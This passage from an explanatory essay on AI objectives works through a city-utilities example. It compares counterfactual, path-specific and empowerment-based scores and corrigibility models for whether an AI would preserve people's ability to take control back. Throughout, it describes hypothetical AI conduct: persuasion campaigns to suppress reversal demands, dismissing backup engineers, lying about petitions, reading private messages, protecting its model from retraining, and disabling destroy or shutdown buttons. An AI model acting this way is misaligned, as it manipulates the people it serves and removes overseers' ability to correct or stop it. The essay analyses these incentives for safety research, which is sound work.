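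In the city, suppose that residents are content today but that half of them would come to want a way back if the AI left them alone. The chance of a demand is 0.40 for residents who are wary and 0.05 for those who stay content, which averages 0.225. With a free campaign that keeps everybody content, the objectives give these scores:

| Action | Future-reward | Current-reward | Counterfactual-evaluator |
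|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the way back, leave people alone | −0.0225 | −0.005 | −0.0225 |
| Keep the way back, shape people | −0.005 | −0.005 | −0.0225 |
| Close the way back, leave people alone | −0.1025 | +0.055 | −0.1025 |
| Close the way back, shape people | +0.055 | +0.055 | −0.1025 |

Only the counterfactual-evaluator objective leads the AI to keep the engineers. Shaping does not raise the AI's score under this objective, and if running the campaign lowers the score at all, the AI does better without it.

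Claim 5 still assumes that people's preferences are private, but residents act on theirs. In the earlier example of residents who can take the utilities back, the AI gained 0.25 by today's standard from a campaign that cut the chance of reversal from 0.30 to 0.05. Suppose that residents who change their minds would value reversal at 1 and continuation at 0, the opposite of today's values. By the standard of the people residents would have become without the campaign, leaving them alone is worth 1, because they get what they want whether or not they change their minds. The campaign is worth 0.75, a loss of 0.25, because with probability 0.25 it prevents a reversal that residents would otherwise have wanted.

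This doesn't happen when people are bad at getting what they want. Without the AI, Charlie would have kept aiming for two units of water a day and drinking one. His counterfactual standard is therefore the same as his initial one, and the AI still gains by making him anxious enough to aim for three.

### Ignoring effects that pass through opinions

Farquhar and colleagues deal with Charlie's case by changing the agent's prediction of events as well as its judges. They divide the state of the world into a delicate part, Z, and the rest, S. To score an action a, the agent works out what Z would be if it took a default action, ā, and then calculates its utility as if it had taken a while Z kept those default values. Apart from a constant, this "path-specific objective" is

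$$\mathcal U^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon)\;=\;\mathcal U_{\pi,\,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon)$$

G′ is the causal diagram without the arrows into Z from the agent's actions and from the rest of the world. π is the policy the agent expects to follow later, ε is the random background terms, and **Z**\_ā is the history of Z under the default. No path leads from the action to Z in G′, so an agent that maximises this objective has no control incentive on Z.

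If the delicate variable is Charlie's target, that target stays at two units throughout the calculation, whatever the AI does. The AI still predicts that a frightened Charlie will drink one unit, and it gains nothing by frightening him. In the running example, residents' opinions affect only the score, so the path-specific objective gives the same numbers as the counterfactual one.

Designers can estimate the default history of Z by simulating a trustworthy policy, applying a rule for how opinions usually drift, or holding opinions at their present value. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a frozen model of people's preferences does the last of these, so current-reward objectives are a special case of their method. Counterfactual reward functions are another special case, which uses a simulated policy.

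The method also removes credit for helping people by informing them. A notice telling residents to boil water from a contaminated reservoir works only by changing what they believe. If the council has marked those beliefs as delicate, the AI calculates that people will drink the water unboiled whether or not it sends the notice, so it has no reason to send it. The council could require such notices separately, or mark only residents' opinions about the handover as delicate, though an honest warning about the water would probably change those opinions too.

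### What the agents did in tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in 2022 with a small "barging" task. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can barge the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself. An ordinary agent does so, takes the short path and collects 10. Its true score would be −1 if it included a penalty of 11 for barging, which the designers didn't think to add. The path-specific agent, with the person's position as the delicate variable, plans as if the person will always be in the way, so it takes the long path and earns 1.

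The agent can still respond when the delicate variable changes for some other reason. In one version, it had a one-in-ten chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes accidentally knocked the person into the river. It then took the short path, since the person was already in the river. It averaged 0.9 by the standard that penalized barging. Whether this flexibility is desirable depends on the case. A city AI that accidentally made its residents indifferent would then treat their indifference as a fact about the world.

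The other test used a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked on an article became more loyal to the platform and so more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Neural networks learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps the training procedure replaced the worst systems with copies of the best. With ordinary scores, this favoured systems that attracted predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues marked preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, and changed the score used for copying so that it used default preferences. They tried all three ways of estimating the default, with 2,000 steps per run and 100 random seeds.

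All three slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, and a simulated random policy worked slightly better than the other defaults. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. The agents no longer gained by changing users' preferences, but some drift remained because the simulated users came to like what they saw, and accurate recommendations showed them the same topics more often. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their preferences a little.

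*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two one-step games. In one, a signaller that is strong nine times out of ten chooses to defend or retreat, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding attack and 1 for the action that suits its type. If the opponent attacks only when the signaller retreats, always defending earns an average of 2.9, while the honest policy of retreating when weak earns 2.8. The ordinary agent learned to bluff. When the researchers removed the signaller's influence on its opponent from the training game, the signaller learned the honest policy.

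In the other game, the signaller observes a number that its partner has to guess, and it can earn reward only by influencing the guess. One time in ten, it would earn more from a particular wrong guess. The path-specific agent learned nothing, because its objective scored every message as equally useless. The boil-water notice raises the same problem. Sahbane and colleagues did better with a "shield", which checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps the previous safe policy if it finds any. The shielded agent learned to report the number honestly. However, the check went through every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games, and the shield needed a safe policy to start from.

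*Resist and Update* (2026) applies a related idea to language models' own answers. It identifies internal features that carry a model's answer, confidence and caveats, and pushes them towards the values they would have if the model had no incentive to misreport. In three model families, this made the answers resistant to improper pressure but still responsive to legitimate evidence. The method requires running the model twice, and a single-run version lost some of the effect. The result is encouraging only as an analogy, because the method adjusts the model that gives the answers, whereas the city needs a prediction of how a whole population would have developed.

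### Influence without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues' method requires delicate variables to be "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already live among influences that pull in many directions. A single harmless-looking behaviour that does damage shows that a variable is unstable, but nobody can test every behaviour to show that it is stable. Residents who get all their news about the utilities from the AI that runs them may have less stable beliefs than voters who read several newspapers.

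A commenter on the forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* gives an example in which removing the incentive to change readers' opinions helps. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a reader leaves at the first one they don't click. The reader clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who reads one panda post clicks on all the later ones. Five panda posts would get 2.0 clicks on average, and five cat posts 0.97. An agent that assumes the reader's opinion of pandas never changes expects only 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats. But if every available post changed people's opinions, the agent would change them whichever it showed.

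Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that a system scored by people's original preferences can still learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating those preferences. Their example is a mobile game that matches new players against opponents. Losing to someone with a flashy, expensive sword convinces a player that the sword is worth buying, although it is no better than an ordinary one. Designers could score the system by what players would have bought with their original ranking of the swords. But a match also affects other things, such as players' knowledge of the game, and designers have to decide whether to hold those fixed too. The problem can arise if one of these other variables is correlated with the ranking. In a reply, one of the researchers behind *Agent Incentives* accepted that there may be subtleties here, and explained that the team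 had added "instrumental" to "control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect.

In the city example, the council might mark residents' opinions of the handover as delicate, but not their knowledge of how to file a petition. The AI gains nothing by changing their opinions, so it stops mentioning the petition system in its letters instead. Demand falls, and people who rarely hear about petitions may also stop thinking of the handover as something they could reverse. The council could close this route by marking knowledge as delicate too, and then look for the next one. But each addition also removes some of the AI's reason to inform people.

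Comparing what an AI does with a default can miss influence that builds up slowly. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. The variable ε\_t (not the background terms of the path-specific formula) is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

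where η is how much the message m\_t builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. If η is 0.1 and reliance never fades, someone who starts out independent will follow the advice about 65% of the time after ten such messages. A check that compared each recommendation with the person's default action would find no difference in any of them.

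Oberman proves that resetting the AI's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. In a worked example, the best policy never builds reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does so in sessions of sixteen. A separate cap on influence limits how much the person can lose, but neither measure restores what they have already lost. Oberman also acknowledges that comparing people with how they would have managed alone assumes they keep their unassisted skills for ever, while real skills decline with disuse. In the default city, for example, engineers still practise every week, even if the actual engineers haven't operated a valve in years.

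### Choosing and estimating the default

The council can't ask the default residents, so someone has to decide which default to use and then predict it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) compares some of the options in work on penalising side effects. Measuring change from the starting state penalises an agent for changes it didn't cause. Measuring from a world in which the agent never acted avoids this. The paper favours comparing, at each step, with what would happen if the agent did nothing now, so that the agent isn't penalised repeatedly for a single action.

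In the city, the choice of default can decide whether the engineers stay. Suppose half the residents would come to want a way back if the default is for the AI to publish all its water tests and maintenance records. If the default is for it to run the utilities but publish nothing, perhaps only a tenth would, because the rest would never hear of a problem. Switching from the first default to the second lowers the expected chance of a demand from 0.225 to 0.085. Keeping the way back then scores −0.0085 and closing it scores +0.0235, so the AI closes it. A default that sounds neutral, such as saying nothing, can therefore be as bad for the residents as a campaign.

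The starting date matters too. If each year's default starts from the residents as they are that year, any earlier side effect becomes part of the standard. A publicity drive that left everyone content, for whatever reason, would make closing the way back worth +0.055 the following year. A default that starts on the day of the handover avoids this, but after a decade it describes a city that split from the real one at the handover. For recommenders, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) suggests comparing users with how they would have changed under random recommendations, as an approximation to having no recommender. It acknowledges that any list of safe changes will be incomplete, so the method also penalises some harmless policies.

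Experiments can't show what the default would have produced once effects run over more than one step. If the AI cuts bills this year, the lower bills affect both next year's maintenance budget and next year's opinions. To calculate the path-specific score, the council needs next year's budget to follow from the lower bills and next year's opinions to follow from the old ones. It could try lower bills in one district and old bills in another, but no district can have both at once. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simulation, or additional assumptions about how the counterfactuals relate, can provide the answer. They add that these approximations remove the control incentive even when they are inaccurate, as long as the estimate of Z doesn't depend on what the agent does. Errors therefore mean that the AI is scored by the wrong evaluators, but they give it no reason to tamper with the real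 ones.

An AI that doesn't know what the default residents would want has a reason to find out. Suppose it is equally likely that everyone in the city would have become wary and that everyone would have stayed content. Without more information, the AI keeps the way back and scores −0.0225 on average. If it knew which was true, it would keep the way back in the wary case, scoring −0.040, and close it in the content case, scoring +0.055. The average is 0.0075, so the information is worth 0.030. The AI would therefore read residents' private messages if they revealed the answer and the penalty for reading them was less than 0.030. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Claims 4 and 5 allow such behavior because they rule out every instrumental goal except the search for information.

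The AI may also disregard what residents ask for. Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update if nobody would have made it under π^safe. Suppose that in the default world the AI runs the pumps but never deals with the public, and residents stay content, with a 0.05 chance of a demand. The real residents have spent two years arguing with the AI about their bills and now want people back in charge, with a 0.40 chance of a demand. Closing the way back scores +0.055 by the default residents' standard and −0.260 by the real residents' standard. The AI uses the default residents' standard, so it closes the way back, even though the real residents changed their minds through honest experience of the arrangement.

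As a partial remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore the possibility that users will change the learning process itself. The agent then has no reason to prevent such a change, and if the counterfactual method starts to cause trouble, users can switch to a rule that always uses the current reward function. The city would have to notice that the switch was necessary and have someone with the authority to make it.

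### Asking every possible self

Carroll and colleagues study the same idea for a single person under the name "natural shifts reward". It weights each possible reward function by its probability at that time if the AI had done nothing:

$$U_{\text{natural}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here π\_noop is the policy of inaction. Scoring this way avoids locking in a person's first opinions, but the result is only as good as how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet, so the AI again pushes him into poetry. Diana would have stayed tired, so the AI never nudges her to exercise. An AI tutor scored this way would have to judge its lessons by the tastes the student would have had without them.

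Carroll and colleagues doubt that any choice of evaluator will suit every case. They call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every reward function a person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous, and so is the city's, where wary and content residents disagree about the engineers. The disagreement would remain even if the AI knew every reward function perfectly.

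One cautious response is to forbid influence altogether. Under "constrained real-time reward", the AI serves people as they are at each moment, but may use only policies under which their cognitive states develop exactly as they would if the AI did nothing. This rules out influence that is a side effect as well as deliberate manipulation, along with the audited accounts and the engineers' drills, since both can change residents' minds. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, only inaction satisfies the constraint.

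Their other proposal permits influence that nobody could object to. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if every possible self likes it at least as much as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\;\ge\;EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

EU\_θ is the policy's expected total reward when θ judges all of it. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one for which no other passing policy is better for some selves without being worse for others. Carroll and colleagues call this objective ParetoUD. Unlike the other objectives they compare, it guarantees that no self would have been better off without the AI.

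Suppose inaction in the city means keeping the engineers and saying nothing. The AI considers closing the way back, or improving the backup so that one demand in twenty fails instead of one in ten.

| Plan | Score by wary residents | Score by content residents | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the way back as it is | −0.040 | −0.005 | yes |
| Close the way back | −0.260 | +0.055 | no |
| Improve the backup at a cost of 0.001 | −0.021 | −0.0035 | yes |
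| Improve the backup at a cost of 0.004 | −0.024 | −0.0065 | no |

The rule protects the engineers without anyone having to predict how many residents will change their minds, but it lets the selves who care least about the backup veto improvements to it. Content residents gain only 0.0025 from the better backup, so they reject any plan that requires a larger loss to get it, even though wary residents would gain 0.020. With the counterfactual-evaluator objective and an expected demand of 0.225, the AI would accept a loss of up to about 0.011.

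The more possible selves there are, the more vetoes the AI faces. Bob's two selves disagree so completely that inaction is the only option both accept, and the same is true of Diana's. Carroll and colleagues accept that this will often happen, and suggest that designers then ask whether to build the system at all. They also acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define.

In the city, that difficulty could reverse the result. Suppose the engineers' contracts expire every December unless the AI renews them. The way back now closes if the AI does nothing, which content residents score at +0.055, and stays open if the AI renews the contracts, which they score at −0.005. Renewal therefore fails the test, however much the wary residents would gain from it, and the AI has to let the engineers go.

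## Measuring options without asking whether people want them

Every objective considered so far values the way back by somebody's opinion of it. The council could instead reward the AI for the way back itself, whether or not anyone wants to use it. In the running example, it would replace the chance of a demand with a fixed weight w:

$$\text{score} = 0.10\,c \;-\; w \times P(\text{refusal}) \;-\; k\,s$$

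P(refusal) is now the chance that the city would refuse a demand if someone made one. Keeping the way back scores −0.10w and closing it scores 0.10 − 0.90w, so the AI keeps the engineers if w is above 0.125. The threshold is the same as before, but the council now sets w, and no campaign can lower it.

In the diagram, the arrow from demand to the score disappears. The evaluator state Θ still affects demand, but no path leads from demand to R, so the AI has no control incentive on Θ. The path through service quality also disappears, so the AI would keep the engineers but let the water turn brown unless the council rewarded it separately for clean water.

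Deciding what the score should count as an option is harder. If the engineers are ready but no resident knows how to file a petition, the city has a way back that nobody can use. To account for this, a measure has to include something about people, which may restore a path through the evaluator state.

### Reachability, attainable utility and empowerment

Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems have proposed measures that don't refer to people. Relative reachability compares the states of the world that are still reachable with those that would have been reachable under a baseline. Attainable utility preservation measures how well the AI could still achieve a set of auxiliary goals. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that a state can remain reachable only because someone else controls access to it. If the AI could rehire the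 engineers whenever it chose, public control would remain reachable even if the AI ignored every resident who asked for it.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, depends on what a person can do. It is the largest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the states that follow. Mutual information here measures how much someone could learn about the outcome from knowing the action. Residents have one bit of empowerment if a petition always returns the utilities to the city and the AI otherwise keeps them, and none if petitioning makes no difference to the outcome.

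Yang and colleagues use a version called effective empowerment, which is calculated from the actions people are likely to choose instead of the ones that would maximise the information. This brings back the path through wants. If petitions always work and residents petition with probability 0.40, their effective empowerment is 0.97 bits. If a campaign lowers the probability to 0.05, their effective empowerment falls to 0.29 bits, because their choice is easier to predict. An AI rewarded for effective empowerment would have no reason to soothe the residents, but its reward would be highest if they were equally likely to petition or not, so it might try to keep the city evenly divided.

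### Counting the goals people could attain

Mutual information also doesn't measure whether people can achieve their goals. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure based on goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises that measure and derives most of its form from axioms.

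A goal g is a set of states in which a person would have what they want. The person's capability to attain g from state s is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the process ends without reaching g, the capability is 0. C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. To calculate the expectation, the AI uses a model of what the person would do if they had goal g.

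The person's individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals they might have:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can choose between k goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so two such goals give one bit and eight give three. The exponent ζ is above 1, which makes reliable options count for more. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. Under this exponent, someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, can reach any one of the four with probability one half. The squared probabilities sum to 4 × 0.25 = 1, and log₂ 1 = 0, so this person has no power.

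To apply this to the city, treat the residents as one person with two possible goals for next year, that the AI runs the utilities or that the city does, and ignore discounting. Residents who want the AI to stay can have that for certain. Those who want it gone succeed with probability 0.90 if the way back is open and 0.10 if it is closed:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{open:}\quad & \log_2(1^2+0.90^2)=0.856\\
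\text{closed:}\quad & \log_2(1^2+0.10^2)=0.014
\end{aligned}$$

Making the change irreversible removes 0.84 bits. A campaign that persuades every resident to stop caring who owns the pipes changes neither figure, because the sum includes the goal of public control whether or not anyone holds it. Heitzig and Potham's AI neither knows nor forms beliefs about people's actual goals, so the diagram no longer has a direct path through what people want.

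### Power across people and time

In a city, an AI could increase the power of some residents at the expense of others. Yang and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They trained the assistant to maximise the user's effective empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost empowerment in 27–96% of the generated worlds. The assistant had no reason to harm the bystander, but its reward did not include the bystander's losses. An AI in the city could likewise reduce residents' options if it increased only the council's.

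Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people in a way that gives most weight to those with least, and then combine the results over time:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(s)&=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}\\
L(s_t)&=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}
\end{aligned}$$

I\_h is the power of person h. The AI discounts the future by γ\_r, and the positive numbers ξ, η and ρ set how strongly it avoids inequality between people, inequality between times, and uncertainty, respectively. If ξ = 1 and two people have one bit of power each, then P = −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If the AI takes away one person's only bit, P falls below 0 no matter how much power the other person gains.

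The AI is more likely to choose an action that leads to a higher L, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest. Heitzig and Potham want this randomness because the measure probably misses some aspects of power, and an AI that fully maximised it might push those aspects to extremes.

### The path through behaviour

The goals in the formula are only possible ones, but the model of how people pursue them has to describe real people. Someone's chance of attaining a goal depends on what they know, what they expect others to do, their habits and how often they make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham let people's behaviour depend on what the AI has done in the past. We can therefore split the evaluator state into wants, which have no direct path to the score, and beliefs and habits, which do:

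$$A \rightarrow \text{beliefs and habits} \rightarrow \text{behaviour} \rightarrow C_g \rightarrow R$$

This path often gives the AI a reason to be honest. Suppose the AI spreads a rumour that the council throws away all petitions, so that only half the residents who want public control ask for it. The residents' capability falls from 0.90 to 0.45, and their power from 0.856 to 0.266 bits. The rumour would help an AI scored on reversal demand, but it lowers this AI's score by 0.59 bits. The AI would gain the same amount by correcting someone else's rumour.

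But true beliefs don't always help people get what they want. Heitzig and Potham expect that the AI might give people false beliefs about each other's behaviour when correct ones would make goals harder to attain. For example, public control might require thousands of signatures, and residents might sign only if they expect their neighbours to. Suppose the campaign succeeds with probability 0.30 when everyone knows that their neighbours are hesitating, which gives residents 0.124 bits of power. If the AI falsely reports a surge of signatures, the probability rises to 0.90 and their power to 0.856 bits. The false report leaves the engineers, the software and the contract unchanged and breaks the council's rule against misleading people, so it is evaluator tampering.

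Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the AI for the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what its own model predicts. This would give the AI a reason to share its model, but a penalty limited to these beliefs would not stop it from lying about other things, such as the cost of public control.

The AI's model of how people behave can also be wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, leading to wishful thinking about people. If the AI wrongly predicts that residents read the small print on their bills, it would count a petition form hidden there as a usable option.

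### What the objective would lead an AI to do

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about simple models of an AI and one person. One concerns the size of a menu. Each extra item makes a new goal attainable but also makes it more likely that the person picks the wrong item. If β measures how reliably they choose, the best number of items is about

$$k\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the person's power is highest with about 6 items. They then pick what they want 60% of the time and have 1.09 bits of power. With 20 items, they pick it only 28% of the time, and their power falls to 0.65 bits. An AI that maximised channel capacity would keep adding items.

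Another result says when the AI would ask for confirmation. The person wants it to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The AI commits to acting after k matching answers, meaning one order and k − 1 confirmations. If the answers don't match, they start again, which takes time. Including the delay, the person's capability to get what they want is

$$C(k)=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}$$

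With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, this gives:

| Matching answers required | Capability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |

The AI therefore asks for one confirmation and then obeys. This result assumes that the AI cares only about the person's present power. The 2025 version of the model discounted delay differently and predicted two confirmations, so the number depends on how the model discounts delay.

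Heitzig and Potham also prove that, with a single perfectly rational person, no option is better for the AI than committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway, and that committing usually helps. People can plan better when they know how the AI will respond. The city's AI might therefore make a binding promise to hand over the control room within 30 days of a council vote.

A less reassuring result concerns two buttons that the AI can enable or disable in this model, one that pauses the AI and one that destroys it. The person has y bits of power in the rest of their life with the AI's help, and a smaller number, x, without it. A working button adds to the person's options, but pressing it takes away the AI's help, temporarily with the pause button and permanently with the destroy button. For most parameter values, the AI disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause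 button enabled unless the person is too likely to press either button or would lose too much help. For example, with y = 100, x = 90, γ\_r = 0.99 and a non-negligible chance that the person would use the destroy button, the AI allows pausing only if the probability of a pause at each opportunity is below about one in eleven.

This is a serious problem for a mandate to preserve options, because taking the utilities back is a way of pausing or permanently removing the AI. The more residents depend on the AI, the more power they appear to lose by doing without it, and the more reason it has to stop them. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance, at every step, that it will break down or turn against people. It would then have a reason to keep residents from depending on it, and the engineers would be valuable as insurance.

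The button model also brings back something like reversal demand. Let p be the probability that the person pauses the AI when they can. If both x and y are large, the AI prefers an enabled pause button to having both buttons disabled when

$$p\,\gamma_r\,(y-x)<1$$

The AI allows pausing only if its help is worth less than about 2.5 bits when p = 0.40, our figure for wary residents, or about 20 bits when p = 0.05. The score with the pause button enabled rises as p falls, so the AI could raise its score by making people less likely to use the button. The general formulas average people's behaviour over all their possible goals, so changing what residents actually want would not lower p. Changing their habits or beliefs could lower it, but Heitzig and Potham's proof doesn't cover this because it treats p as fixed.

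They offer other predictions, including the one about false beliefs, as hypotheses without formal analysis. They expect the AI to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, usually to divide resources equally, and to withhold the means of self-harm unless it thinks the person is very unlikely to use them. The AI might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by doing research and sharing findings that only it can understand.

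In the only experiment in these two papers, a robot and a simulated person shared a small grid with a key and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told which square the person wanted to reach. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour in a tiny world. The robot had no way to mislead anyone, so the experiment doesn't test the more worrying predictions.

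### Scoring what the AI believes

Even a purely physical measure of options needs information about the engineers and the plant. If the council relies on a video of the annual drill, the AI can fake the video. Everitt and colleagues discuss a solution by the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who proposed calculating the reward from the AI's own beliefs about the world. An AI plans using a predictive model, which summarises past observations in a "belief state". A drill staged with actors may fool the council, but the AI's belief state should still show that nobody can run the plant by hand.

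This works only if the reward function reads the belief state correctly. Suppose the AI stores 90% confidence that the backup works as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function returns the first number. After more training, the AI might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Its reward would then be 0.1 when it was 90% confident that the backup worked and 0.9 when it was 90% confident that it didn't, so it would have a reason to dismiss the engineers. Everitt and colleagues use this kind of reversal to show that a change in the model can change the AI's preferred behaviour when nothing in the world has changed.

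The AI might respond by protecting its predictive model from further training. If the reward function is fixed and the predictive model is private, a TI-considering AI may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model (Claim 8), but a TI-ignoring AI has no instrumental goal to influence it (Claim 9).

Even if the AI leaves its model alone, it may find situations in which the reward function misclassifies its beliefs. For example, the function might have learned to recognise a backup from cases in which engineers were on the payroll. The AI could keep the engineers on the payroll but never let them operate the plant. It would know that they had forgotten how to run it, but the function might still classify its beliefs as "backup available". ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

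The AI may also not know whether anyone can still run the plant by hand. Its belief state contains only what it can infer from its actions and observations, which may not reveal the answer if nobody has tried for ten years. Everitt and colleagues suggest a reward function that grants reward only when it is clear that the task has been completed, which gives the AI a reason to find out. The council could withhold the reward until the engineers have completed a real drill. It would be much harder to check the AI's beliefs about what thousands of residents would do if they wanted public control.

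### Which options are worth counting

A critic might say that options are worth very little if nobody understands or wants them. Heitzig and Potham's measure partly accounts for understanding, since a menu too long for people to use lowers their measured power. It makes no similar adjustment for options that people understand but don't care about.

Suppose the AI could let each resident choose one of eight colours for the water bill. If this choice is independent of who runs the utilities, it adds three bits to each resident's power. Closing the way back removes only 0.84 bits, so if the savings from dismissing the engineers paid for the coloured paper, each resident would gain 2.16 bits overall. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can be misspecified or manipulated, for instance because some goals have many more variations than others. They suggest instead treating every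 state in the AI's model as a possible goal. But if the model records the colour of the bill, it would still contain eight states where the council sees one.

The obvious remedy is to give more weight to goals that people are likely to have. Heitzig and Potham propose this as a middle ground, in which the AI learns about actual goals and replaces the plain sum with an expected value. This restores the path through wants. Suppose the AI takes the chance that residents want public control to be 0.40 before a campaign and 0.05 after it. With ζ = 2, their power becomes:

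| | Way back open | Way back closed | Lost by closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | −0.114 | −0.727 | 0.613 |
| After the campaign | −0.014 | −0.073 | 0.059 |

If the AI scores later states with the weights it will have by then, the campaign raises its score, and closing the way back lowers the score by only about a tenth as much. The council could fix the weights in advance, but then it would be relying on today's opinions, or on its own judgement of which wishes matter. A measure of options that ignores what people want must therefore count options they don't care about. I expect any practical version to compromise by using a short list of important options whose weights the AI can't change.

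Some researchers instead treat protecting people's ability to choose as a separate aim from doing what they ask. *Position* (2024) argues that an AI that is truthful and does what people intend can still fail them, because it can manipulate their intentions. It concludes that designers may need to protect long-term human agency explicitly. In the city, residents might sincerely ask the AI to dismiss the engineers. An AI that followed only their intent would do it, but one that also protected their agency would hesitate, particularly if its own letters had given them the idea.

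*ComBodied Agents* (2026) suggests evaluating agency along several dimensions instead of with one score. An AI can complete a task and still fail if it hides important trade-offs, presses people towards a choice, makes decisions hard to reverse or increases dependence on itself. The council could test separately whether the engineers can run the plant, whether residents know how to ask for it back and whether they understand what it would cost, so that the eight colours of bill would not make up for a failed drill. An AI that maximises a single quantity would still need weights for these measures, but the council could avoid setting them by requiring a minimum on each.

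Heitzig and Potham describe a similar use of their own measure. The AI would serve its users as usual but take only actions that it expects to keep long-term human power at least as high as if today's level lasted. In the running example, this limit would prevent the AI from closing the way back, however much money that saved. But if the council still scored the service by refused demands, the AI would gain from a cheap enough campaign, as it does under a future-reward objective when it cannot dismiss the engineers. To remove the AI's reason to campaign as well, the council would have to judge the service by something other than the residents' requests, such as laboratory tests of the water.

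## Protecting people's ability to ask for reversal

The council could also leave the score alone and restrict what the AI may do to the people who make requests. This is part of what researchers want from corrigibility. In the definition Soares and colleagues proposed, a corrigible system tolerates or assists people's attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves people's ability to correct it as it modifies itself and builds new systems. In the city, such an AI would hand over the plants on request, tell residents the truth about the service, and report a fault in the petition form. Any software it had written for the pumps would also obey the city.

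In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) turned much of this informal list into conditions on a causal influence diagram and proved what those conditions guarantee.

### The shutdown problem

In their "shutdown problem", the AI makes one decision before a person can ask it to stop and another afterwards:

$$D_1 \rightarrow H \rightarrow D_2 \rightarrow S \rightarrow U$$

D₁ and D₂ are the AI's decisions (in the city's diagram, D stood for demand). H is the person's request, with H = 0 if they ask the AI to stop. S is whether the AI and any systems it has built actually stop, with S = 0 if they do. U is the person's utility.

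The diagram also describes reversal if H = 0 is a demand to return the utilities and S = 0 means the city runs them again. The AI's letters and campaigns are part of D₁, and its response to a demand is D₂. D₂ is separate from S because the AI might give the council every password and still leave behind a billing system that only the AI can control.

Carey and Everitt describe a highly capable chatbot that maximises the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can keep the conversation going by disobeying, for instance by opening a new chat window after the person asks it to stop. It can also shape the conversation so that the person never asks. A rule that it must stop on request prevents the disobedience but does not stop it from shaping the conversation in this way.

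In another of their examples, an AI obeys every request and still does harm. Its overseer is equally likely to want it to stop or to continue, and asks for whichever they want unless the AI manipulates them. If it does, they sometimes don't ask it to stop when they want it to, and they lose 4 units of utility when that happens. Their expected utility is then −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI shut down.

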